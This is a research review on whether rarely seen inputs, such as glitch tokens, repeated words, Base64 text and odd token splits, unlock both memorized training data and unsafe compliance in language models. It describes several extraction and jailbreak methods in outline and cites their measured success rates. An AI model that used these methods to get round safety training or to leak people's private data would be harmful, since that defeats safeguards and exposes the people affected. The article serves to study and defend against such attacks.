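# Do rarely seen inputs unlock both memorized data and unsafe behavior in language models?

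## How a model comes to store text, refuse requests and meet unfamiliar inputs

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. Developers fit the model to an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web, and then train it further to act as a helpful assistant and refuse harmful requests. The resulting model sometimes recites passages from those documents, including private details, and sometimes complies with requests it should have refused.

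Unusual inputs have led models both to reveal memorized text and to answer harmful requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT repeat a single word over and over. It printed the word several hundred times and then began printing other text, which in one case was a stranger's email signature with contact details. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found, through an error in an unrelated experiment, that one stray character in the formatting around a harmful request led several openly available chat models to answer when they would normally have refused.

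A repeated word or a stray character contains no argument, threat or role play, so its meaning can hardly explain its effect. Almost nobody writes either kind of input. A model's behavior on an input comes from its training on similar inputs, and where there were few of those, its developers have little reason to expect the behavior they trained for. On this view, the recited signature and the missing refusal have the same cause, too little training on unusual inputs, and one fix might address both. But the resemblance could be superficial. An input may be rare among web documents, or rare among the far fewer conversations that teach a model to refuse, and these two kinds of rarity may have different effects.

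### Tokens and the vocabulary

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model works on these numbers.

Most vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding, which *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) traces to a 1994 data-compression algorithm. The procedure starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbors occurs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). In the sample "cat cat cat car can", ignoring spaces, the most frequent pair is "c" and "a", with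 five occurrences, so "ca" becomes a token. The most frequent pair is then "ca" and "t", with three occurrences, so "cat" becomes a token too. If merging stops there, the tokenizer encodes "cat" as one token, "car" as two, and "tar", which contains no merged pair, as three.

Frequent strings thus become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several tokens. Very common characters also seldom stand alone. English has a space before almost every word, so the merges join the space to the word that follows. Lin and colleagues point out that a space that forms a token by itself is therefore fairly rare in training text.

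Modern tokenizers usually start from the 256 possible values of a byte, so they can encode any string in any script. Their vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3, according to Schaeffer and Koyejo. Some newer designs read bytes directly and need no token vocabulary, but most open models still have one.

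The vocabulary has to exist before training starts, because training gives each entry an embedding, a list of numbers that the model uses whenever that token appears. Developers build the tokenizer separately or reuse someone else's. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, trained its open Olmo 3 models with a tokenizer derived from one of OpenAI's, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe how this separation can leave a string that was common in the tokenizer's sample almost absent from the model's own training text. The string stays in the vocabulary, but the model is barely trained on it. Researchers call such an entry a glitch token.

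### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of real text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An optimization routine then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

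The quantity that the routine tries to lower is the loss: the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for a text of $L$ tokens, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

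where $p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$ is the probability of token $t_i$ given all the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the cost rises steeply as the probability falls towards zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is about 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If it had given every token a probability of 0.99, the perplexity would have been 1.01.

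*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes low perplexity as meaning that a model is not "surprised" by a text, so low perplexity can suggest memorization. But a text can also have low perplexity because it is predictable. The numbers from one to a hundred do, and so does a word repeated hundreds of times, because the next token is easy to guess even though hardly any documents look like that. Perplexities are also not comparable between models with different tokenizers. For example, Schaeffer and Koyejo derive that an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 50,000 with GPT-2's tokenizer and 262,000 with Gemma 3's.

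*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) notes that the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every stretch of text in the training set, so training can push a model to store text word for word. With training sets as large as today's, no model comes near that optimum, and the average loss on training text can be close to the average loss on unseen text. But because that average covers billions of passages, the model can still have memorized many of them verbatim.

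Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues documents. Given a question, the model may give an answer or list five more questions, as on an exam paper, because both are plausible continuations.

### Packing documents together

Documents vary in length, but training uses sequences of equal length. Developers therefore join documents end to end, with an end-of-text marker between them, and cut the result into fixed-length pieces, a process called packing. The marker is a special vocabulary entry that does not represent ordinary text. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) describes a version that discards whatever part of the last document does not fit in a piece. For most of Olmo 3's training, the pieces were 8,192 tokens long, so one might hold a recipe, a marker and the first half of a court ruling.

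When a marker separates a recipe from a ruling in the training data, the recipe doesn't help a model predict the ruling. Nasr and colleagues argue that a model therefore learns to "reset" at the marker, disregarding everything before it and predicting as if at the start of a new document. Inserting the marker would be a direct way to make a model ignore its instructions, but OpenAI's interface does not let users do this.

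The strength of this habit should depend on how developers pack documents together. A model uses earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which developers can restrict so that each token draws only on its own document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with this restriction, and Ettinger and colleagues applied it in a late stage that trains Olmo 3 on long documents. If the restriction applies from the start of training, the model never has an unrelated document to disregard, so the argument for a learned reset is much weaker.

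### Safety training and the chat template

Safety training comes later and teaches a model to behave as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. Much of the literature calls it alignment, or treats it as part of "post-training". It usually begins by training the model on example conversations, with the same kind of loss as in earlier training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, applies the loss only to the assistant's tokens, so the model learns to produce the answers and not the questions.

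The model is next trained on comparisons between answers. For each harmful prompt in that study, the model produced three answers. Where these included both a natural refusal and an unsafe reply, the two formed a training pair with the refusal as the preferred answer. The data also contain harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones ("Write...", "Explain..."). Without them, nearly every short request in the safety data would have been paired with a refusal, and a model could have learned to refuse such requests whatever their content. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The resulting refusals often begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize", according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024).

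In a chat, the input to a next-token predictor must also mark whose turn it is. A fixed wrapper called the chat template does this. It holds the developer's general instructions, labels each speaker's turn and ends with a label for the assistant. The chat software places the user's words inside the template, which the user doesn't see. The model still continues the whole conversation as a single document, and its answer is the text that follows the last label. Nasr and colleagues point out that users of a chat model can't enter half a sentence and have the model continue it directly, as users of a base model can, because the output always begins after the assistant's label.

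Each family of models has its own template, and its safety training uses that template. Lin and colleagues regard this uniformity as a possible weakness, because a model trained on only one input format may behave differently when the format changes slightly.

Models also receive little safety training. *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists the training data of one open model, OLMo 2 32B. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two others.

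| Model | Pretraining tokens | Post-training tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 4,575 billion | 1.6 billion | about 2,900 to 1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 8,000 billion | 37.5 billion | about 210 to 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5,930 billion | 45 billion | about 130 to 1 |

Even these ratios flatter safety training, because post-training also covers mathematics, programming and other skills, and refusals make up only part of it.

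One reason for the imbalance is that web text only has to be collected, whereas somebody has to write or generate every example conversation and then check it. Another is that a small number of example conversations seems to have a large effect. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to make precise, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more later training, so the hypothesis is at best incomplete. If the hypothesis does hold for refusals, most of what the model stored in pretraining is still there after safety training.

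The imbalance also means that whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the stage of training. Coverage, or how much a model has trained on similar inputs, can be ample in pretraining and close to zero in safety training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, give the example of text in a machine encoding, which large models probably learn to read from the web but the people who assemble safety data probably never include. A glitch token, by contrast, lacks coverage even in pretraining. The boundary between the stages is not fixed, since safety can also be brought into pretraining. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) discusses attempts to do this, and warns that merely filtering out unsafe text would leave a model unable to handle unsafe inputs.

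### Memorized text, extraction and safety bypass

Memorized text is training text that someone can get the model to reproduce, verbatim unless stated otherwise. A realistic phone number that the model made up is not memorized, because it was not in the training data. A famous poem or software license that the model reproduces counts as memorized, even though reproducing it doesn't violate anyone's privacy.

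Extraction means recovering memorized text by querying the model. Someone who already has a document can prompt the model with its opening lines and check whether it produces the rest. This is a good test of memorization, but it reveals nothing new to that person. Extraction becomes a threat when it works for people who do not have the document.

A safety bypass, or jailbreak, is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the response is on the topic of the original request. This condition matters especially for strange inputs, because a model may respond to them with gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help.

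The two failures can coincide. Wei and colleagues include leaking personal information among the behaviors that developers train models to avoid. If an odd prompt leads a model to give out a real person's address from its training data, that is an extraction and may well be a safety bypass too. If a study counts such cases as both, the two failures will be correlated in its results, whatever causes them.

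## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

In *Exploiting Latent Space Discontinuities for Building Universal LLM Jailbreaks*, Paim, Mansilha and colleagues (2025) explicitly claim that a model's internal representations are unstable where training data are sparse, and that inputs that land there can both defeat its safety training and draw out its training data. Their evidence cannot settle whether this is true. They anonymized the seven language models they tested, so nobody can check how well training covered the inputs. They had no matched control, so their results do not separate the effect of rare text from the effect of everything else in the prompts. Their extraction test used 12 generated images and no text. They call their results preliminary, and nobody appears to have published a follow-up in 2026.

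A better test has to begin with the word "rare", which has at least three meanings here.

### Three meanings of "rarely seen"

An input may be rare in pretraining itself, and glitch tokens are the clearest case. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described a set of odd tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave their blog post its title. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that the models could not correctly repeat these tokens and that the tokens' embeddings lay close to the average of all embeddings. One might expect to find embeddings there if training had hardly changed them.

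Other inputs are common in pretraining but rare in safety training, such as a greeting encoded in Base64, where "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". Wei and colleagues call it mismatched generalization when a model's abilities extend to such inputs but its safety training does not. Their examples include requests for an answer in JSON, a common data format, so these inputs can look ordinary.

Finally, an input may have an unfamiliar arrangement or length even though every token in it is familiar. Examples include a common word repeated several hundred times and a word split in a way that the tokenizer would never choose. A tokenizer with a token for "cat" always uses it, so the model's training data never contains that word as "c", "a", "t", although it does contain each letter as a token. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks using text split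 in such ways. With random splits, the best model kept 93.4% of its usual performance and the worst kept 73.1%. With every character as a separate token, the figures were 90.8% and 62.0%.

Base models, by contrast, answered such text with garbled spelling. Zheng and colleagues traced the difference to training on example conversations. Both kinds of model seem to treat the odd splits as misspellings. A base model continues in the same misspelled style, whereas a chat model has learned that its answer doesn't have to resemble the question.

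So an input can be absent from both stages of training and still cause little trouble, and here the later training made the models more robust. A defender of the coverage claim could reply that "c", "a", "t" is close enough to "cat" to count as covered. That may be true, but if the only evidence of closeness is that the model handled the input, no result could count against the claim. A test has to measure coverage separately from the failures that poor coverage is supposed to explain.

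The meanings of "rare" also overlap, because safety data are so scarce that almost anything rare in pretraining is rare in safety training too. An experiment with glitch tokens therefore can't show whether coverage in pretraining or in safety training matters, though one with Base64 can, at least roughly.

### The claim in formal terms

Almost every prompt longer than a sentence or two is unique, so it makes little sense to ask how often a model has trained on exactly that prompt. The useful unit is the form of the input, written $x$: "a question in Base64", say, or "one word repeated 500 times". Let $c(x)$ be the model's coverage of that form, in pretraining or in safety training; a test has to specify which. (*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the same word for something else, the probability that a pretrained model gives to good responses.)

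Let $L$ be the event that the model outputs memorized text, and $U$ the event that it complies with a harmful request in that form. The weak version of the claim is that both become more likely as $c(x)$ falls. Two unrelated mechanisms could produce that pattern. The full version adds an internal change $M$, which becomes more likely as coverage falls and which makes both failures more likely. If $m(x)$ is the probability of $M$ for inputs of form $x$, then

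$$\Pr(L\mid x)=\ell_0+(\ell_1-\ell_0)\,m(x)$$

$$\Pr(U\mid x)=u_0+(u_1-u_0)\,m(x)$$

where $\ell_1$ and $u_1$ are the chances of the two failures when $M$ occurs, and $\ell_0$ and $u_0$ the lower chances when it does not.

Suppose, hypothetically, that $M$ raises the chance of leaking from 0.1% to 3% and the chance of unsafe compliance from 2% to 60%. A form that triggers $M$ half the time would then leak in 1.55% of responses and obtain unsafe compliance in 31%. For a form that triggers it a tenth of the time, the rates would be 0.39% and 7.8%. Both rates depend on the form only through $m(x)$, so if one is plotted against the other, all forms should fall on a single rising line. Real data would be noisier, and $M$ may come in degrees, but ranking the forms by either rate should at least give roughly the same order. A form that leaked heavily but never obtained unsafe compliance would count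 against the claim.

Philosophers call this pattern a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they sometimes share tainted food. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. On nights with tainted food, however, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's. In Hans Reichenbach's term, the food "screens off" one illness from the other.

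Once a researcher knows how often each form triggers $M$, also knowing that form's leakage rate should not improve predictions of its rate of unsafe compliance. If it does, there is a second common cause, or the researcher has measured $M$ badly.

The principle applies only to distinct events. A dart that lands in a small circle also lands in the larger circle around it, and that correlation needs no causal explanation. The same problem arises when a study counts leaked personal details as both extraction and a safety bypass. A fair test would measure $U$ with harmful requests unrelated to training data.

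One candidate for $M$, on the leakage side, is a sustained rise in entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means the model is very uncertain. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts to the base model Llama 2 70B, each telling it to repeat a token. The model stopped repeating in 78% of cases, and where it went on to recite training text, a sustained rise in entropy came first. Ko and colleagues regard the rise as necessary for this kind of recitation but not sufficient.

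The candidate on the safety side is different. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the change safety training makes to a model's parameters strongly affects how the model processes a plain unsafe request, but has little effect on successful bypasses, which the model processes much as if they were safe.

These do not look like the same event. The model in the repetition experiment stops following its instructions, whereas a model that complies with a harmful request is following them. $M$ would have to cause both behaviors. A return to base-model behavior might do so, since a base model recites familiar text and has no particular tendency to refuse, but that proposal is already very close to a rival explanation.

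### Shared suppression

The rival claim is that safety training hides memorized text and unsafe behavior without removing either, so anything that defeats the training exposes both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports a similar argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact, and that later training on unrelated tasks may accidentally bring them back.

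The evidence for memorized text is fairly direct. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens. It supplied the missing text exactly in 3.5% of cases. A related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation did so in 75%. ChatGPT had not lost the passages, since it had produced all of them before.

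Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found a similar gap between two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The base model readily reproduced text from copyrighted books, and the chat version hardly did. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, restored most of the lost recall when the dataset was Haruki Murakami's novels.

The size of these effects is disputed. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the paper's main measure because it counts matches of only five words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Short matches can occur by chance or come from the plot summaries in the prompts. But Cooper also calls it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text memorized earlier, so there is much stronger support for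 the direction of the effect than for its size.

One result in Liu and colleagues is hard to explain by shared suppression. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels brought out about as much memorized text as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought out very little. If fine-tuning only removed suppression, the machine-written stories should have brought out the text too, unless they left the model's refusals intact. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to training on text like that seen in pretraining, which they say reconnects the model to what it stored.

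Shared suppression partly overlaps with the coverage claim when "rare" means rare in safety training. A model learns suppression from a limited set of conversations, and that suppression may not extend to a form those conversations never included. If the model then answers a harmful request in Base64, low coverage and failed suppression are both true descriptions of the same event, and $M$ is the failure of suppression.

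The explanations make different predictions in other cases. If shared suppression is right, low coverage is only one of several ways to defeat safety training, and a well-chosen prompt in plain English could work as well. Rarity in pretraining should have no effect of its own, so a glitch token should not make a base model leak more memorized data, because a base model has no safety training to bypass.

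### Separate causes

The two failures may also only look alike. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists several factors that make training text more likely to be memorized or easier to extract: duplicated passages, larger models, longer prompts, and rare or unique sequences. "Rare" here describes the stored text, not the prompt. A model might output a unique serial number in reply to an ordinary question. Most of these factors have no obvious connection to refusals.

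Refusals can also fail for reasons unrelated to coverage. Wei and colleagues describe one such reason, which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can put these aims in conflict by including a harmless-looking instruction that the model would have to disobey in order to refuse. Such prompts can be in plain English. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the instructions in one of them, GPT-4 gave no restricted answer to any request in the dataset. The reversed prompt was about as unusual as the original, so rarity can hardly explain the difference.

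Coverage could still matter under this explanation, but not through an internal change shared by refusals and leakage. It might affect refusals but not leakage, or affect each through a different mechanism.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Low coverage | Shared suppression | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Rare inputs increase leakage, if pretraining coverage is what matters | Memorized text comes out without any rare input | Leakage depends on the stored text and on how much of it the prompt supplies |
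| Ordinary prompts to chat models | Both failures stay near their lowest rates | Both failures appear if the wording defeats safety training, however common the wording | Either failure can appear without the other |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Little change on familiar inputs | Both failures increase together, even on familiar inputs | One, both or neither may increase, depending on the data |
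| Equally rare inputs | Similar rates of each failure | Only inputs that defeat safety training have an effect, and they expose both | Rates differ, and the worst inputs for one failure need not be the worst for the other |
| Remedies | Training on unusual inputs reduces both failures | Wider safety training helps until someone finds another way around it; removing the stored material lasts | Each failure needs its own remedy |

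Base models offer the clearest test of whether pretraining coverage has an effect. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three whose training data are public. They prompted each model with only the marker that begins a document, or with that marker and one common word. In three of four pairings of model and dataset, these prompts drew out about as much training text as the first 50 tokens of real training documents did, or more. For Olmo 3 32B, the score for near-verbatim overlap was 0.025 with the marker alone and 0.009 with the real openings. The real openings scored 4 to 57 times higher than natural sentences that did not occur in the training data.

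Few inputs are better covered in training than the marker that begins a document, yet prompting with it drew out more memorized text than prompting with sentences the models had never seen. The coverage claim implies the opposite. This result doesn't refute the claim, because everyday sentences are hardly strange inputs, even when they are new to the models, and because most of the recited text was licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the data. But it does show that leakage doesn't require a rare prompt.

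The fine-tuning results so far favor shared suppression. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, and fine-tuning on novels brought back memorized books. Neither kind of fine-tuning makes an ordinary request rarer in the earlier training data. But these were different experiments on different models, and fine-tuning changes many things at once, so the two failures could still have separate causes. Measuring both in the same fine-tuned model would be a better test.

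A remedy that reduces both memorized-text leakage and unsafe behavior is weak evidence that they share a cause. A filter that rejected every unusual prompt would reduce both wherever unusual prompts trigger both, whatever the mechanism. A better test would train a model on one unusual form of prompt, using only harmful requests and refusals, and then check whether prompts in that form still extract memorized text. If leakage did not change, that would favor separate causes. If it fell, the coverage claim and shared suppression would both remain possible, and the next step would be to try a bypass in ordinary language on the same model.

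## Finding the inputs a model has hardly been trained on

Coverage is easiest to measure for single tokens, because researchers can check a finite vocabulary entry by entry. This work began by accident when Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, were sorting the embeddings of GPT models into clusters of related words and looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster. The same few strings kept turning up, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", and they had no apparent connection with the words around them.

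Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens. They gave the few thousand it failed to repeat to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 tokens that ChatGPT could not reproduce either. About 241 of these were fragments of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed as "sovereignty". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". GPT-3 sometimes evaded the request ("I can't hear you"), spelled out an unrelated word, insulted the user or produced nonsense such as "You are a banana."

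Some replies also varied between attempts, even though the program was set to always pick the most probable token and should therefore have given the same answer every time. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost exactly tied in probability and that tiny rounding errors decided between them.

### Where glitch tokens come from

Many of the strings seemed to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads, which Rumbelow and Watkins suspected were missing from the more carefully selected training text. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes a likely case, in which GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl" or "JDL". The string may come from the Reddit user davidjl123, who posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. That many posts would have been enough for the string to get its own token, but if the forum was missing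 from later training data, the token would hardly have appeared there.

For most models, researchers can only guess where a glitch token came from, but the tokenizer data of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, are public. Land and Bartolo traced several of its glitch tokens to single documents. One file illustrated long variable names by repeating a string of Latin filler text, and another listed Wordle solutions by dialect, which put a Swiss German word into the vocabulary. A single repetitive file can create a token because byte-pair encoding counts how often a string occurs, regardless of how many documents contain it.

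A token can also be rare when its text is common, because byte-pair encoding keeps every intermediate piece in the vocabulary after merging it into something longer. *A new class of glitch tokens* examines " practition", which is in GPT-2's vocabulary alongside " practitioner" and " practitioners". The tokenizer nearly always merges " practition" into one of the longer tokens, so the model rarely receives it.

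### Land and Bartolo's detection method

Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary is slow, and a failure doesn't show that too little training on the token caused it. Land and Bartolo's three-step method starts from the model's weights instead.

They first convert each token to text and run the tokenizer on that text. If the result is a different token or sequence of tokens, they set the original token aside as unreachable, because ordinary text never produces it. They also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character, because these are hard to put into a test prompt.

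Next they compute an indicator of how much training each remaining token received. For each token, a model has one embedding that represents it in the input and another, the output embedding, that the model uses to calculate the probability that the token comes next. In some models the two are the same list of numbers.

Where they are separate, the input embedding is the simpler guide. Prediction errors change it only when the token occurs in the input. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, so the embedding of an unused token drifts towards zero. The indicator is the length, or norm, of the input embedding $e_i$:

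$$\lVert e_i\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_k e_{ik}^2}$$

Where the two embeddings are shared, this does not work, because every training step changes the output embeddings of all tokens. The model has to give a low probability to each token that did not come next. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed the same way, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their output embeddings $o_j$:

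$$u=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}o_j$$

They then calculate how far each token's direction is from that average, using the cosine distance:

$$d_i=1-\frac{o_i\cdot u}{\lVert o_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

In two dimensions, if $u$ is (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) points the same way and has distance 0, while a token at (4, −3) is at a right angle to $u$ and has distance 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. A small distance from $u$ suggests that a token has barely been trained.

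In the last step, Land and Bartolo verify the 2% of tokens that look least trained. They put each token into three repetitive prompts, one of which repeats it several times. A normal token becomes very probable in such a prompt, so they count a candidate as confirmed to be undertrained if its probability stays below 1% in all three.

Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo v1.7, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, because its training data are public. The indicators tracked how often each token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude. When they ran the verification prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed. Of those, 175 were among the 993 that the indicator had ranked as least trained, so testing only those 993 would have found 92% of the failures.

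The indicator is more useful than the list of confirmed tokens for testing the coverage claim, because it is computed from the weights and so measures coverage separately from behavior. The list contains only tokens that have already caused one kind of failure.

### How many there are

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
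| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 175 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Confirmed tokens typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B has only ten, probably because its developers built the tokenizer on the Pile, the same text they used to train the model. OLMo v1.7 reuses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training text and has 175. GPT-J likewise reuses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training text and has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed for GPT-J but not for GPT-2. These comparisons are good evidence that the mismatch between tokenizer and training text causes most of the problem.

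The counts are still a rough measure. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, although they have the same vocabulary, so the count may depend on a model's ability to copy as well as its training data. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested candidates failed, which suggests that more such tokens lie beyond the 2% cutoff.

### Wider definitions

Other researchers define glitch tokens by behavior alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895 glitch tokens. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, it produced random characters in 72% of cases and repeated the question or asked for clarification in 24%.

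By this definition, glitch tokens are not rare. Li and colleagues found that they made up more than 2% of all tokens in three datasets of example conversations. One of their examples is "doesn", which the chat model Vicuna could not spell. "Doesn't" is common in English text, so Vicuna must have seen the token many times in training. It presumably learned to use the word without learning its letters.

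In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied the same three tasks to ten models, most of them newer, and classified 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. They found 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. A list this long mostly identifies tokens that models handle badly, and many of them may be well covered in training. The failures can still matter. When asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, one model described a fort-building game, but it answered correctly when the name contained a space.

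Newer detection methods mainly make the search faster or more accurate. *GlitchProber* (2024) looks for abnormal activity in the model's intermediate layers. GlitchMiner, which *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* describes, searches for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions as uncertain as possible. Ko and colleagues saw a sustained rise in uncertainty before Llama 2 recited training text, so the tokens GlitchMiner finds would be natural candidates for a leakage test of the coverage claim.

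### Whether they release memorized text or unsafe answers

Nobody appears to have published such a test. There seems to be no measured case of a glitch token releasing memorized text by itself.

The closest evidence that rarely seen inputs draw out memorized text is anecdotal. A few of GPT-3's replies to Rumbelow and Watkins resembled stock text, including part of an American emergency-broadcast test announcement and a website notice denying permission to view a page. These texts are short and widely copied, and Rumbelow and Watkins don't report comparing the replies with training data. Most of the other replies they list are too odd to have come from a document.

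Land and Bartolo did find one way a strange input might cause leakage. StarCoder2's vocabulary has no entry for one byte value that almost never appears in normal text, so the tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker. If StarCoder2 has learned to treat the marker as the start of a new document, the byte could have much the same effect as the document-start marker that led the base models tested by Barmina and colleagues to recite memorized text. But the cause would then be a marker the model has seen very often, and the byte's rarity would matter only because it exposes a gap in the tokenizer.

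There is more evidence on safety. The insults that Rumbelow and Watkins recorded, and a similar one in Li and colleagues, did not involve harmful requests. Tang and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment in *GlitchPatch*. They put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three chat models, and an AI judge found 23.4% of the replies unsafe. When they replaced the glitch tokens, where they had a suitable alternative, with other tokens that spelled exactly the same text, the rate fell to 6.1%.

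| Model | Unsafe replies with glitch tokens | Unsafe replies after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |

The characters stayed the same, so the wording cannot explain the drop. This is the closest thing to a measured case of glitch tokens causing unsafe compliance. However, Tang and colleagues give no rate for the same requests without the inserted strings. They also drew the tokens from their broad list, so the result doesn't show that the rarest tokens caused the effect.

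The replacements complicate the coverage claim. Each one splits the text in a way the tokenizer normally would not, so the repaired prompts were also unusual in one sense, but they led to fewer unsafe replies. A single token that the model handles badly seems to be less safe than an unusual sequence of tokens that it can handle.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, an average unsafe rate of 96.36%, which fell to 2.87% after editing the embeddings of glitch tokens. This large drop suggests that the tokens contributed a great deal. But the tests used what the paper calls "straightforward exploitation methods", so the 96.36% does not measure the effect of adding one glitch token to a plain request. Neither study measured leakage of memorized text, so neither can show whether the same tokens cause both failures.

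### What a list of bad tokens misses

Two well-trained tokens can form a pair that rarely appears in a model's training data. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 16.4 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test one by one. Most rare pairs are probably harmless, since models constantly receive new combinations of words.

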